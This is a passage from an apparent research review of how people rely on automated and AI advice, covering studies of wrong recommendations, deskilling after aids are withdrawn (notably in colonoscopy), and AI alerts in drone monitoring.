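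But a time limit does not reproduce the other demands of a dynamic task. After 2.5 seconds, a new display appears and a missed target has no further consequences, whereas an air traffic controller who resolves one conflict late may have less time for the next.

Textor also increased the time pressure by testing maps with six taxis and six customers, which raised the number of possible pairings from nine to 36 within the same time limit. On these maps, the single recommendation no longer clearly helped more when right and hurt more when wrong. Textor suspected that the task had become too hard. People may have been guessing or running out of time whatever the aid showed them. Textor noted that an earlier experiment with military cadets had found that wrong advice did harm under high workload.

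The older adults had 20 seconds for each map and the students had 13. The older adults had scored lower on a test of working memory and took longer, but they were about as accurate as the students and were no more affected by wrong advice. The extra time may have helped them compensate. Because the two age groups had different time limits, the experiment cannot show how either would have done with the other's limit.

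Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used a simulated flight, which came closer to a dynamic task. Pilots dealt with ice building up on the aircraft, often for more than 65 seconds after it began to form. One display showed information about the icing, and another told the pilots what to do. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse with the commands than with the information or with no aid. The icing got worse while they decided, so delay had consequences. This makes it plausible that the greater harm from wrong recommendations also occurs when a situation is changing, but it does not show that the change caused the harm.

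### Secondary tasks

Some of these experiments added another task to make the work more like an operator's. In the taxi task, a call sign appeared every six seconds, and participants had to click a button when they saw a particular one. Textor included this because complacency has been linked to competing tasks. Looking at the call signs takes time away from checking the recommendation.

Everyone in the taxi experiment did the secondary task throughout, so the results cannot show how much it contributed. Participants also did poorly on it, averaging between 53% and 60% depending on the aid. They may have kept up their accuracy on the taxis by ignoring call signs. If so, wrong advice would have done more harm had they given both tasks equal attention.

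Rovira, Zinni and Parasuraman (2002) found a similar pattern when people performed several tasks at once in a flight simulation. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, particularly when the aid was usually reliable. But Galster and Parasuraman mention no secondary task in the aircraft identification or visual search experiments, and wrong advice reduced accuracy in both. Having other tasks may make people less careful with advice, but wrong advice seems to mislead them even when they have only one task.

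### What separate trials leave out

The experiments with aircraft, battlefields and taxis are good evidence that people make more errors when an aid recommends a wrong answer than when it gives wrong information. The pooled analysis includes two of these studies, but they added nothing to its evidence on how people perform when they return to manual work.

Participants in the battlefield task could forget each map as soon as the next one appeared. So even if wrong recommendations sharply reduce accuracy on separate maps, we cannot infer that they would also make a controller lose track of traffic.

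Longer sessions can change how people respond to advice. McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2003) had people do the battlefield task for either 10 or 30 minutes. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information in both cases, but they also slowed responses more in the longer session. The task had no continuing situation to lose track of, so tiredness or fading attention more likely explains the slowing. A delay that grows over a session is not enough to show an out-of-the-loop effect.

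These designs also provide little evidence about an aid's first failure. In the taxi experiment, the aid was right for at least the first nine trials of each block of 50, then wrong on ten of the remaining trials. Participants therefore saw 60 wrong answers over six blocks. They were also told beforehand that the aid was imperfect.

The experiments also do not show how people recover when the aid stops. Crocoll and Coury compared people who had an aid with people who had never had one, so nobody had to return to unaided work. A fifth session without the aid would have tested whether people who had relied on recommendations had become slower or less accurate at identifying aircraft on their own.

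## One-shot classification with machine-learning advice

Machine-learning models learn to classify cases from examples. Experiments on their advice usually have the same structure as the aircraft and taxi tasks, except that people mostly work at their own pace. Experimenters measure accuracy, how often people follow the advice, or both.

### The standard design

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed the early experiments, mainly from conferences held between 2018 and 2021. Participants predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a hotel review was fake. Many of these tasks came from public datasets of separate cases with known answers, which make it easy to train a model and score participants. This convenience probably helped the format become standard,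 but because the cases are separate, participants have no continuing process to supervise.

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023 and finds mostly simple exchanges, with little back-and-forth between the person and the AI. The review excludes studies of robots and games because they allow more complex interactions. Such studies are also the most likely to involve a changing situation, so research on AI assistance as a whole is probably more varied than the review suggests.

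*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) later recorded the experimental design used for each result.

| Feature of the design | Results, out of 370 |
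|---|---|
| The AI offered one answer | 283 |
| People could see the advice while deciding | 236 |
| People answered first, then saw the advice | 114 |
| No practice cases | 215 |
| No feedback on the right answer | 272 |
| One session only | 332 |
| A second task at the same time | 0 |

The median was 30 cases per person, far fewer than the 2,400 pairs of aircraft that Strickland and colleagues used. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online.

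Recent experiments more often ask people to answer before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. In 20 of them, people answered both before and after seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and seven simulated the AI. The studies averaged about 309 participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) found that many experiments with crowd workers pay a flat fee, so participants earn no more by checking carefully.

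### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified samples that contained dark and light cells in different proportions. Some had help from a simulated AI, which gave wrong recommendations for samples with 60% dark cells. The table shows results for the two most evenly mixed kinds of sample, which were the hardest to classify.

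| Sample | AI's advice | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark cells | Right | 87% | 97% |
| 60% dark cells | Wrong | 96% | 65% |

People without the AI were nearly always right about the samples it got wrong, so most errors on those samples came from following the advice. Another group, warned that the AI could make mistakes, did little better, at 68%. Results varied widely between participants. Some probably followed nearly all the wrong recommendations and others almost none.

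*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) tested a more specialised judgement at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The participants were technical experts who decide whether a document contains classified information by comparing it with a written guide. In the first experiment, 14 experts each judged 24 excerpts, each about ten lines long, from documents on a weapon system. Half the excerpts came with a right suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The researchers rotated the excerpts so that different experts saw the same text with different suggestions.

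The researchers measured how well the experts told classified from unclassified text with an index called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of classified excerpts that a person marks as classified, F is the share of unclassified excerpts that they mark as classified, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the person does no better than guessing. Correct suggestions raised d′ above its unaided level, and incorrect suggestions lowered it.

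For security reasons, Stites and colleagues published only changes in accuracy. When a machine-learning model labelled classified text as unclassified, accuracy was 25% lower than without a suggestion. The same mistake by a rule-based model had no detectable effect. The machine-learning label came with highlighted terms and a score, while the rule-based label had no explanation, and the researchers think the extra information made experts more likely to follow the label. But the labels also came from different kinds of model, and each expert saw only a few excerpts of each kind, so this is weak evidence against explanations.

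Wrong suggestions could also slow decisions, as they did when Strickland and colleagues had people judge pairs of aircraft. Experts took longer to recognise an unclassified excerpt when a model had labelled it classified, probably because they reread it to make sure.

In the second experiment, seven experts read whole documents of up to 113 pages with an interactive version of the guide. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled their accuracy and cut their time by 42%. Finding the relevant passage takes longer in a whole document than in ten lines, which may be why correct suggestions saved time in this experiment. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy, but the estimate was compatible with anything from an 85% fall to a 113% rise.

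In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which 2,784 crowd workers checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the figure suggested for each was correct. For one table, for example, the suggestion was that the company's indirect emissions for 2020 were 533 according to the AI. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes language models had made in earlier work. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

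The workers judged about two thirds of these suggestions correctly, whereas accepting every suggestion would have been correct 43% of the time. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes the AI caused. Someone who doesn't understand the rules might well choose a wrong figure without any advice.

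Half the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other workers did, but also fewer right ones, and they were no less accurate. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to intervene without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If right suggestions improved accuracy, the drop within each group overstates the harm from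 wrong ones.

### Errors people would have made anyway

People who agree with wrong advice may have made the same mistake on their own rather than followed the advice. An experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* can separate these two explanations, because in one condition the AI's advice appeared only when it contradicted the person's first answer. In about 26% of the cases that the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same error and saw no advice. In the other 74%, the person's first answer was right, and people kept it 84% of the time after seeing the wrong advice.

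By these figures, people ended up wrong in about 38% of the cases that the AI got wrong, but they had made roughly two thirds of those errors before seeing any advice. A simple count of agreement with the AI's wrong answers would treat all of these errors as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis report that many recent studies count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Measured this way, people in the face-matching experiment kept a right answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, and corrected a wrong answer 59% of the time when the advice was right.

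*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also compares people's answers before and after advice, using X-ray images. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than the 31 points in the cell experiment, where people could see the advice before answering. The tasks and participants differed too much to attribute the whole gap to when people saw the advice.

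### Doing worse than the AI alone

The pooled results from Vaccaro and colleagues are the best-known evidence that people often work poorly with AI. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison gave −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for tasks such as writing, although the 0.19 could be due to chance.

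The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combinations did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54), but better than people alone when people were better (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that earlier researchers had tested with the same interface and AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
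| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people did worse than the AI because they did not follow its advice enough. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 73%, but people scored 69%, so rejecting advice must have lost them more right answers than it gained. They probably followed some wrong suggestions too, but overreliance does not explain the loss. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain why the bird classifiers gained so much.

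A g below zero is not evidence of an out-of-the-loop effect, because it averages over cases with right and wrong advice and compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone. In the hotel task, that was the AI, not people working without AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The tasks varied widely and included writing, so these figures do not update the findings on one-shot classification. But the basic pattern is the same as in the earlier analysis, even though almost all the studies are different and the models are much newer. Results were better when people and AI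 handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

### Causes of the out-of-the-loop effect in these experiments

In the standard design, participants can't lose track of an ongoing situation, because each case starts afresh. A 113-page document comes closest to an exception, since the reader has to remember earlier pages, but the pages don't change and the reader can turn back.

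Changed feedback plays little part either, although highlighting can steer people towards some parts of the evidence. Most experiments never tell participants the right answer, which makes the AI's reliability hard to learn. In the life-support simulation, a light stayed red after a wrong repair, but a person who mislabels a photograph just sees the next one. Automation doesn't cause this lack of feedback, though, because people who label photographs without AI would also not find out whether they were right.

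None of the 370 results came from an experiment with a second task, so the competition for attention that seems to produce complacency was missing. Participants can still check less to save effort, especially if they earn a flat fee. The crowd workers rejected fewer figures when a rejection meant more typing, which shows that even a little extra effort can affect what people do.

Sessions are usually too short for a severe loss of vigilance. The workers in the emissions experiment took about 55 seconds per table, and at that pace a typical set of 30 cases would fall within the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described. A single short session is also a poor test of skill loss, and lay participants may have little skill to lose.

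Passive processing is possible when the advice is visible from the start. If people have to answer first, they must form their own judgement, which removes much of the opportunity for it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this difference within one task, in which participants searched for rare cancers on mammograms and a computer marked suspicious areas. Those who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks immediately, and raised no more false alarms. This is good evidence that the timing of advice affects how people search. In the face-matching experiment, people also followed advice less when it appeared only after a disagreement than when it was visible from the start, but overall accuracy did not reliably differ.

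In the standard design, the model can fail only by giving wrong advice. Many participants may accept a wrong label without having lost awareness of a process, become tired or forgotten how to do the task.

### What the design does well

These limits also make the format useful for studying how people weigh advice. At Sandia, different experts saw the same excerpt with a correct suggestion, a wrong suggestion or none, so the researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the text. That is much harder in an air traffic simulation, where how hard a conflict is to spot depends on where the person was looking and what else they had to do. A one-shot experiment can also include many wrong suggestions, so researchers can estimate how often each person follows them.

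Some real work has the same structure. A radiologist may read a queue of scans from unrelated patients, and the Sandia experts review one document after another. Companies also pay people to check the labels an AI assigns to text or images. A one-shot experiment models this work more closely than a simulated power plant does. The main differences are that the real queue may last all day and that what people are looking for may be rare.

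### Rare errors and long runs of cases

Wrong advice is unusually common in these experiments. It made up a third of the suggestions on the Sandia excerpts, 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists, and four of the seven that Beck and colleagues scored. Participants have good reason to stay alert when an AI is wrong this often, so the results may not apply to an AI that is wrong once in several hundred cases.

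People often miss things that seldom occur. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 as a set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, when cancer was rare, than in the later session, when half the cases had it. Normal work differs from a research session in other ways, but *The message matters* cites many laboratory experiments in which people missed more targets as targets became rarer.

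Stites and colleagues point out that people could become more likely to miss AI errors as models improve and the errors become rarer. This would not necessarily be an out-of-the-loop effect, because people also miss rare targets when they search without automation. If someone overlooks the one wrong label in 200, rarity alone could explain it. To find out whether the AI made misses more likely, an experimenter would need another group to search for equally rare targets without help.

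There is less evidence on whether checking declines during a session. In the emissions experiment, workers averaged 71 seconds per table on the first three tables and 48 seconds on the rest. They may have checked less, but they may also have become faster with practice, or the first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may have taken longer to read. Time is also a poor measure of checking here, since workers spent about as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right.

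Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well the workers judged the next seven. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, students who had seen one wrong diagnosis rarely followed another. Those students had learned to run the system and could find out that a repair had failed, while a crowd worker who accepts a wrong figure may never realise it was wrong.

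*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also suggests that feedback matters. People in the study had repeated conversations with AI models that argued for particular answers. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People adjusted how much they relied on a model only when they learned the right answers. Steady reliance over a series of cases may therefore mean that people have learned nothing about the AI, rather than that they are checking it equally carefully each time.

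When people can learn, their use of advice may improve over a session. In three datasets that recorded people's choices case by case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Of the ten studies with feedback in the 2024 meta-analysis, only three reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

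Berger and colleagues also compared experiments with and without feedback, using the same measure of whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two alone. The estimate was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither differed clearly from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People may need to learn when to trust an explanation before it can help them. However, no experiment gave feedback to one group and withheld it from an otherwise identical group, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

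## What happens when the aid is taken away

The standard experiment on AI advice leaves the AI on through the last case. An experimenter can instead switch it off and test how well people judge further cases by themselves. This is the closest that one-shot work comes to measuring return-to-manual performance, and the same test works in dynamic tasks. But performance can drop after the aid is withdrawn for several reasons, even if people never lost track of anything.

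### Lost skill, missed learning and lost awareness

A radiologist who read scans unaided for ten years and then used AI for two may have lost some skill, while a trainee who has used AI since their first day may never have acquired it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls these problems deskilling and never-skilling. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) also treat them as separate risks in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*.

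An air traffic controller whose automation stops with eight aircraft in the sector may have a different problem, lost awareness. They still know how to keep aircraft apart, but they have not been following where these eight are going. The problem would disappear if they started again with an empty sector. Radiologists start again with every scan, so losing the aid between scans would not cause this problem.

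The three causes predict different results.

| Cause of the drop | Compared with the person's own earlier unaided scores | Compared with people who never had the aid | If the aid disappears between separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Worse | Worse | The drop remains |
| Missed learning | The same or better | Worse | The drop remains |
| Lost awareness | Worse until the person catches up | Worse until the person catches up | No drop |

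To tell them apart, an experimenter would test people before they get the aid and include a group that never gets it. The experimenter would also remove the aid halfway through a case for some people and between cases for others.

Changed habits are harder to distinguish from lost skill. Someone used to an aid may stop looking too soon, and will then score as badly as someone who has forgotten what to look for. Recording how long people search can help tell the two apart. Asking people to take more care can also help, because a habit should be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

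### Finding a hostile ship

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, removed an aid from a task in which evidence builds up over time. Each of 126 people recruited online steered a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. The other five followed their own courses. Every ship made about a quarter of its moves in a random direction, so no single move revealed which one was hostile. Participants made between five and 35 moves, watched how the other ships responded, and then named the hostile ship and its behaviour.

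Patton and colleagues distinguish dynamic decisions from static ones, in which a person makes one choice from a fixed set of evidence. In a dynamic decision, the evidence arrives in stages, and the person forms a provisional view, revises it and decides when to stop. The person's own actions can also produce the next piece of evidence, as when a doctor tries a treatment and sees how the patient responds. Patton and colleagues argue that remembering earlier states puts a load on working memory that a one-shot decision does not. As of 2023, they knew of only one earlier study of automated help with dynamic decisions.

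The task is still less dynamic than air traffic control, because the other ships moved only when the participant did, so participants could stop to think without the situation changing.

From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship whose moves best fitted hunting or shadowing, and it updated after every move. Half the participants also saw the reason, for example, that Ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. Everyone did eight trials without the aid, then 16 with it, then two more without it.

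| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First eight trials, without the aid | About 50% |
| 16 trials with the aid | 75% |
| The aid alone | 87% |
| Last two trials, people who had seen reasons | 50% |
| Last two trials, people who had not | 39% |

With the aid, people did better than before but worse than the aid alone, as is usual when AI outperforms people at one-shot tasks. They chose the highlighted ship on 87% of trials, including 71% of the trials when it was the wrong one. These figures imply they rejected about a tenth of the right highlights. Because the aid was usually right, this lost them more correct answers than they could have gained by rejecting wrong highlights. They also had to name the ship's behaviour, which they got wrong 7% of the time even after choosing the right ship.

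Patton and colleagues expected the aid to free people's attention for learning the task, so that they would do better on the last two trials than on the first eight. Instead, people did significantly worse. The difference between people who had and had not seen reasons could be due to chance. Patton and colleagues conclude that people learned little while the aid was on, probably because the task left them too little spare capacity.

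Lost awareness cannot explain the drop. Participants were told in the instructions that the aid would be gone for the last two trials, and the ships started each trial in new positions, so nobody had to take over a chase halfway through. Missed learning cannot fully explain the drop either, because people who had only failed to improve would have stayed at about 50%.

Some of the drop may have occurred because people had got used to deciding with the aid's help and stopped too early without it. With the aid, they had needed only about 16 moves per trial. On the last two trials they made about 17, compared with an average of 20 across all the unaided trials, and people who made more moves were generally more accurate. But two trials per person are not much evidence, and no group worked unaided throughout. People may also have been tired at the end of a 45-minute session, although Patton and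 colleagues point out that accuracy had not declined within the earlier blocks.

### Learning with predictions and then losing them

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with the comparison group that the ship experiment lacked. In it, 291 people in Great Britain each made 60 investment decisions. For each decision, participants saw forecasts from four fictitious experts, chose a risky or a safe investment, and then found out which would have paid more. They earned more money for better choices.

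The experts' reliability followed a hidden rule. In a good economy, the first expert was right 80% of the time and the second only 50%, and in a bad economy these figures reversed. The other two experts' reliability also switched. The economy stayed the same for five decisions at a time, and participants learned whether it had been good or bad only after the fifth. They could work out the rule by comparing the forecasts with the results, and the instructions said that doing so would benefit them.

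For the first 30 decisions, 149 of the participants also saw a prediction from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions then disappeared without warning.

| Group | Best choice, first 30 decisions | Best choice, last 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Had predictions at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

This is good evidence of missed learning. Nobody knew the rule beforehand, so participants had no skill to lose. They also didn't need to keep track of a changing situation, since the screen listed the earlier forecasts and results from the same five-decision series. The people who had seen predictions chose correctly 61.3% of the time in their first five decisions without them, while the other group had managed 55.6% as beginners. The people who had seen predictions had therefore learned something, but less than they would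 have by working alone. This makes lack of practice a more plausible reason for the slow decisions in Endsley and Kiris's route task.

The gap of 3.2 percentage points is small, and somewhat less certain than Bauer and colleagues' test implies, because the test treated each person's decisions as independent. The gap was between four and five points over the first ten decisions without predictions and about two points over the last five. The group may have caught up, as Bauer and colleagues infer from this, but its accuracy did not reliably rise during the second half.

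The predictions still helped overall. On average, each person gained about three and a half correct choices while they had the predictions and lost about one afterwards. The balance would be worse for someone who had to work without the aid for a long time, or whose unaided mistakes did more harm.

People relied on the predictions more as the first half went on, and became less likely to overrule the wrong ones. By chance, the first prediction was wrong for 12% of the group, about 18 people, which allows a rough test of whether this reliance held back learning. These people overruled later predictions more often than the rest did. After the predictions were removed, they chose correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the rest. Their accuracy was about the same as that of people who had never had predictions. With so few people in the smaller group, this is only weak evidence that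 reliance held back learning.

Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after every decision, unlike in most experiments on AI advice. Without that feedback, people working alone might not have improved either, in which case there would have been no learning for the AI to impair. If an experimenter removes an AI after 30 cases without feedback and performance does not drop, this does not show that the AI is harmless to learning.

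### Experienced doctors in Poland

Neither experiment could show whether AI erodes a skill that people have had for years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such erosion among 19 doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

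In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on live colonoscopy video. Because of an ongoing trial, the system ran on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

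Colonoscopy lies between a one-shot and a dynamic task. Each patient is a separate case, but the doctor must spot growths on live video and can miss one that passes out of view. Still, the AI was off throughout each unaided examination, so the doctors never had to take over from it partway through. Lost awareness is therefore an unlikely cause, and these doctors had learned to work without AI long before. The remaining explanations are lost skill, changed habits or something unrelated to AI.

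The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

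The patients may also have differed. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. No centre went without AI over the same months, so we can't tell how much detection would have fallen anyway.

A further reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit because the doctors in the unaided group have become worse. But the rates with and without AI would both have fallen if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas or doctors were busier.

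Some of the fall in adenoma detection may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, and the two with the lowest rates fell much less. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Doctors who find more adenomas also have more room to decline, so this pattern does not rule out an effect of AI.

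If AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, as Osmani also points out. It is more plausible that the doctors changed how they searched the image. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who expect AI to mark growths may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That would be sensible while the AI is on but would lead to missed adenomas when it is off.

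In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as generating a hypothesis and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in their study.

### Later evidence from colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

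| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the less experienced doctors. Their detection rate looks higher after AI than before, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. These doctors had also gained many months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. The result for the experienced doctors is firmer. Their odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by about a quarter at most, whereas the best estimate from Poland was a fall of 31%.

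Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the harm may fade once the AI is gone. This would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a hospital with AI in half its examination rooms. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates improved. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

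The studies may also disagree because they counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors were probably missing smaller or less serious growths. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed the same drop in detection.

People who learn with AI do not always perform worse without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each group then did 3,000 unaided examinations. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of them, and the others in 30.3%. With only three doctors in each group, individual talent could explain the difference.

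If the benefit is real, it may come from the kind of help the aid gave. The model in the investment experiment gave people the answer, so they could earn money without studying the forecasts. The colonoscopy system only pointed to a place on the screen, and the trainee, under supervision, still had to steer the camera and judge what was there. Orzeszko and colleagues suspect that trainees learned from the frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. By this reasoning, an aid that circles part of a photograph should hold back learning less than one that supplies the label.

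### Which costs need a dynamic task

People can miss out on learning a task just by using an aid repeatedly. In the investment experiment, this happened within half an hour, in a task that did not change while people thought. It can also happen to anyone who labels photographs, if they still have something to learn and get enough feedback to learn it.

Skill loss does not require a dynamic task either, since people can fall out of practice at any judgement they stop making. But the evidence that AI advice causes skill loss is weak, and the loss may take longer to develop than the three months in the Polish study. Bad habits could form much faster, and the results of both the ship experiment and the Polish study are consistent with bad habits.

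Loss of awareness requires a process in which earlier events still matter, and an aid that is lost while the process is running. None of the studies of ships, investments or colonoscopies took the aid away midway through a process. The air traffic simulation did, because its automation missed conflicts, without warning, among aircraft already in the sector.

In the pooled evidence on return to manual control, much of the average drop in performance came from the two life-support experiments, in which students did not have to take over halfway through a fault that the aid had been handling. Some of the best-known evidence for an out-of-the-loop effect may therefore reflect lost practice, which could also affect a person labelling photographs.

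The ship task could separate the two causes if an experimenter switched the aid off after the fifteenth move on some trials and before the first move on others. When the aid went off mid-trial, participants who had watched only the highlighted ship would have to start gathering evidence about the other five, and the extra moves they needed would measure their lost awareness. Any drop in performance on the trials that began without the aid would have to come from skill, learning or habit.

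## AI assistance in tasks that unfold over time

In Patton and colleagues' experiment, the ships moved only when the participant did. Das, Demberg and Feit's *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) used a task that continued whether or not participants acted. Participants monitored four delivery drones while an AI assistant warned them aloud of problems. The researchers measured which problems participants caught and, separately, what they believed about the situation afterwards.

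### Alerts about four drones

The screen showed 24 numbers, six for each drone, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click on any that crossed a danger threshold. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so participants could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding an alert. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and had three or four problems.

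Before each scene, a briefing told participants about some of the problems to come. It covered about 75% of the problems in ten of the 20 scenes (which Das and colleagues call high awareness) and about 30% in the other ten (low awareness).

Of the 114 participants, 56 had a standard assistant that named each problem in full, in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other 58 had a planner that took the briefing into account. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner could say just "battery low" and use the time it saved to warn about something else. After these short alerts, people's first click was right 93% of the time, compared with 29% for someone going by the words alone.

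| Problems people caught | Planner | Standard assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| High awareness | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Low awareness | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems that arose late in a scene | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The difference under high awareness could be due to chance. The planner helped most when the briefing had left people uninformed, because the planner used its speaking time on problems they did not expect.

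After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 numbers they thought had become critical. Although people with the planner had caught more problems, their beliefs were no more accurate than the other group's. They could evidently act well on an alert without keeping better track of the scene. One said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up", and another struggled to answer the questions at all.

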